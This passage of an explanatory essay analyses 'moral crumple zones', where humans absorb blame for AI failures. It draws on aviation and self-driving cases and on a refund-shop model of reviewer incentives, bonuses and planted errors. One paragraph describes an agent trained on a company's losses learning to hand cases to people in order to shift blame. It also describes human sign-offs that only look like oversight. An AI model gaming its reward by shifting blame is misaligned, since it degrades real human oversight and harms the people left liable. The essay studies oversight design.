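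One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots put the plane into a stall and never recovered. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' errors, but because of automation they had little practice flying by hand at that height, and they had to take over just when the speed readings had failed.

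JOLT Digest, a publication of Harvard's technology law journal, applies the idea to a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. The safety driver, whose job was to watch a system that nearly always worked, was streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver. The driver bore some of the blame, but people's attention tends to drift when they watch a reliable machine for long periods, and the company had relied on the driver's attention to keep the car safe.

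Krook's case of an unknown user supports the same conclusion. If nobody can trace the person behind an agent, the worker is the only human the police can find, so the police have a strong reason to look for a way to hold the worker responsible.

#### Why a company might want a person to blame

Suppose the shop's agent gets 20% of refunds wrong, and each mistake costs 20, shared in proportion to blame. If the shop takes all the blame, it loses an average of 4 per refund. It then pays a freelancer 0.1 to sign off each refund without really looking. Just as many refunds go wrong, but if customers, managers and courts put 60% of the blame on the freelancer, the shop's average loss falls to 1.6, a saving of 2.4 per refund for a fee of 0.1.

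The laboratory experiments on delegation showed that real people do assign blame this way to some extent. Nobody seems to have measured how often companies place people in a chain for this reason, and some companies would place them there simply because they believe a human check works.

The shift in blame affects the agent if the shop trains it on the losses that the shop pays. The agent's blame share for a failure that passes through a person is then 0.4. In the refund model, with full credit and a delegation cost of 1, the agent would transfer cases to anyone who is right more than 72% of the time, although a transfer benefits everyone taken together only above 83%. This can happen without anyone at the shop intending it, because the other 60% of the loss is missing from the shop's accounts and therefore from the agent's reward.

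Sometimes the person nearest the mistake should be liable. Lawyers answer for the documents they file, even if an AI system invented the citations in them. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Unlimited Liability* notes that doctors and financial advisers face similar risks, and that professionals may be unable to detect the errors for which they are liable. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, which presents an economic model by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, finds that making the operators of an AI system liable, instead of its developers, can be desirable only if it leads the operators to monitor the system. Liability therefore does some good when it falls on a lawyer, who can look up a citation, but much less when it falls on a freelancer who has five seconds and a one-line summary, and so can only take the blame.

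### Paying people to keep checking

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, found that the obvious remedy, paying the freelancer to check properly, becomes more expensive as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a more general version of the result.

The difficulty is that the shop can't see effort, only whether the refund was right. Suppose it pays a reviewer a bonus R for each right refund. The AI makes an error with probability ε. A proper check costs the reviewer t in time and attention, and catches an error with probability d. A reviewer who checks nothing still gets the bonus whenever the AI is right, which is 1 − ε of the time. Checking raises this chance only by εd, so it is worth the reviewer's trouble only if

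R × εd ≥ t, or R ≥ t / (εd)

When errors become ten times rarer, the bonus has to become ten times larger, and the shop pays it on nearly every case.

The table uses the refund model, where a right refund is worth 30 more to the shop than a wrong one. A check costs the reviewer 0.5 and catches 80% of errors.

| AI error rate | Value of a check to the shop | Bonus needed | Average pay per case |
|---|---|---|---|
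| 20% | 4.8 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 12.5 | 12.4 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 62.5 | 62.4 |

At an error rate of 20%, the shop gains by paying for checks. At 10% and 5%, a check is still worth more than the 0.5 of effort it takes, but the shop would have to pay more than the check is worth, so it does better to drop the reviewer and accept the errors. At 1%, checking isn't worth the effort, even if the shop could see that effort and pay for it directly.

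The shop may prefer a worse AI. With an error rate of 20% and a paid reviewer, it earns 5.8 per case. If a new model cuts the error rate to 15%, the shop earns 5.1 with a reviewer and 5.5 without one, so it earns at least 0.3 less per case than before. Knowledge at Wharton, which summarises the research for managers, lists all three responses: delaying better AI, relying on AI alone, and choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

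Yin and colleagues prove that pay must rise without limit as the error rate ε falls, under any rule that depends only on whether the answers are right, including random spot checks and comparisons between reviewers. But their lower bound on pay is much weaker for these more complicated rules. For a reviewer who cares only about average pay, it grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, so a fall in the error rate from 5% to 1% raises it by only about half. Some of these rules might therefore stay affordable even at quite low error rates.

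The result also assumes limited liability, meaning that pay can't fall below zero. Suppose the shop could instead fine the reviewer 12.5 for every missed error. At an error rate of 5%, that fine is just enough to make checking worthwhile, and a flat wage of about 0.63 would cover both the effort and the occasional fine. This would keep people checking at low cost to the shop, but it would expose them to fines of 20 times what they earn per case. At an error rate of 1%, the fine would have to be 100 times the wage. A moral crumple zone closely resembles this arrangement, except that the person who bears the penalty doesn't receive the wage that makes it fair.

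#### Evidence about effort

Experiments support the idea that people check less when they have less incentive to. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people without suitable incentives to verify AI advice tended to accept it, even when their own judgement would have been better. It also found that bonuses that changed with the situation improved results, but made the work more tiring, and people completed fewer tasks.

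*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy was to automate the confident cases and send the uncertain ones to people. This policy removes people from much of the work without any paradox about pay, because their effort goes where errors are more common.

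The contract model also assumes that reviewers know how often the AI is wrong, but they may not. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how misjudging the error rate affects reviewers' effort. A reviewer who thinks the error rate is 1% when it is really 5% would want a bonus five times as large to check the work as one who knows the true rate.

#### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose an affordable way to keep people checking. The shop plants some wrong answers among the cases it gives the reviewer and pays a bonus only for catching these. If one case in ten contains a planted error, a bonus of 6.3 per catch is enough to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer, and it costs the shop an average of 0.5 per case. This cost stays the same as the AI improves, because the reviewer's chance of earning a bonus depends only on the planted errors.

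The planted errors have to look like the AI's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot them and ignore everything else. Mistakes that somebody has already corrected are a good source. The shop also has to make sure a planted refund never reaches a customer's account.

### Adding a person and removing one

A company may add a person to the chain to share blame, or remove one to avoid paying for careful checks. It can also share blame with a person who doesn't check carefully, so the two incentives don't simply cancel out. The next table compares the shop's options at an error rate of 5%. As before, the freelancer who signs without checking takes 60% of the blame. In the other rows, the shop bears every loss.

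| Arrangement | Refunds that end up right | Average value to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works alone | 95% | 8.5 |
| A freelancer signs without checking | 95% | 9.0 |
| A reviewer gets a bonus for right refunds | 99% | −2.7 |
| A reviewer gets a bonus for catching planted errors | 99% | 9.1 |

Without planted errors, the shop makes the most profit when a person signs off on the work without improving it. An outsider would see a human in the process and might mistake this for oversight. Planted errors make real checking only slightly more profitable than signing off alone, so a shop that found them awkward to set up might not use them.

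The shop may drop the freelancer too. The signature saves the shop 60% of its average loss from errors, so the saving shrinks as errors become rarer. Once the error rate falls below about 0.8%, the saving doesn't cover even the fee of 0.1, and the shop does better with the agent alone.

This changes if a single failure can cause an enormous loss. With an error rate of 0.1% and a loss of 5,000 per error, the same signature saves 3 per case. A company's incentive to keep a person who signs without checking is therefore strongest where failures are very rare and very serious. In those jobs, attention is hardest to sustain and the person who signs has the most to lose.
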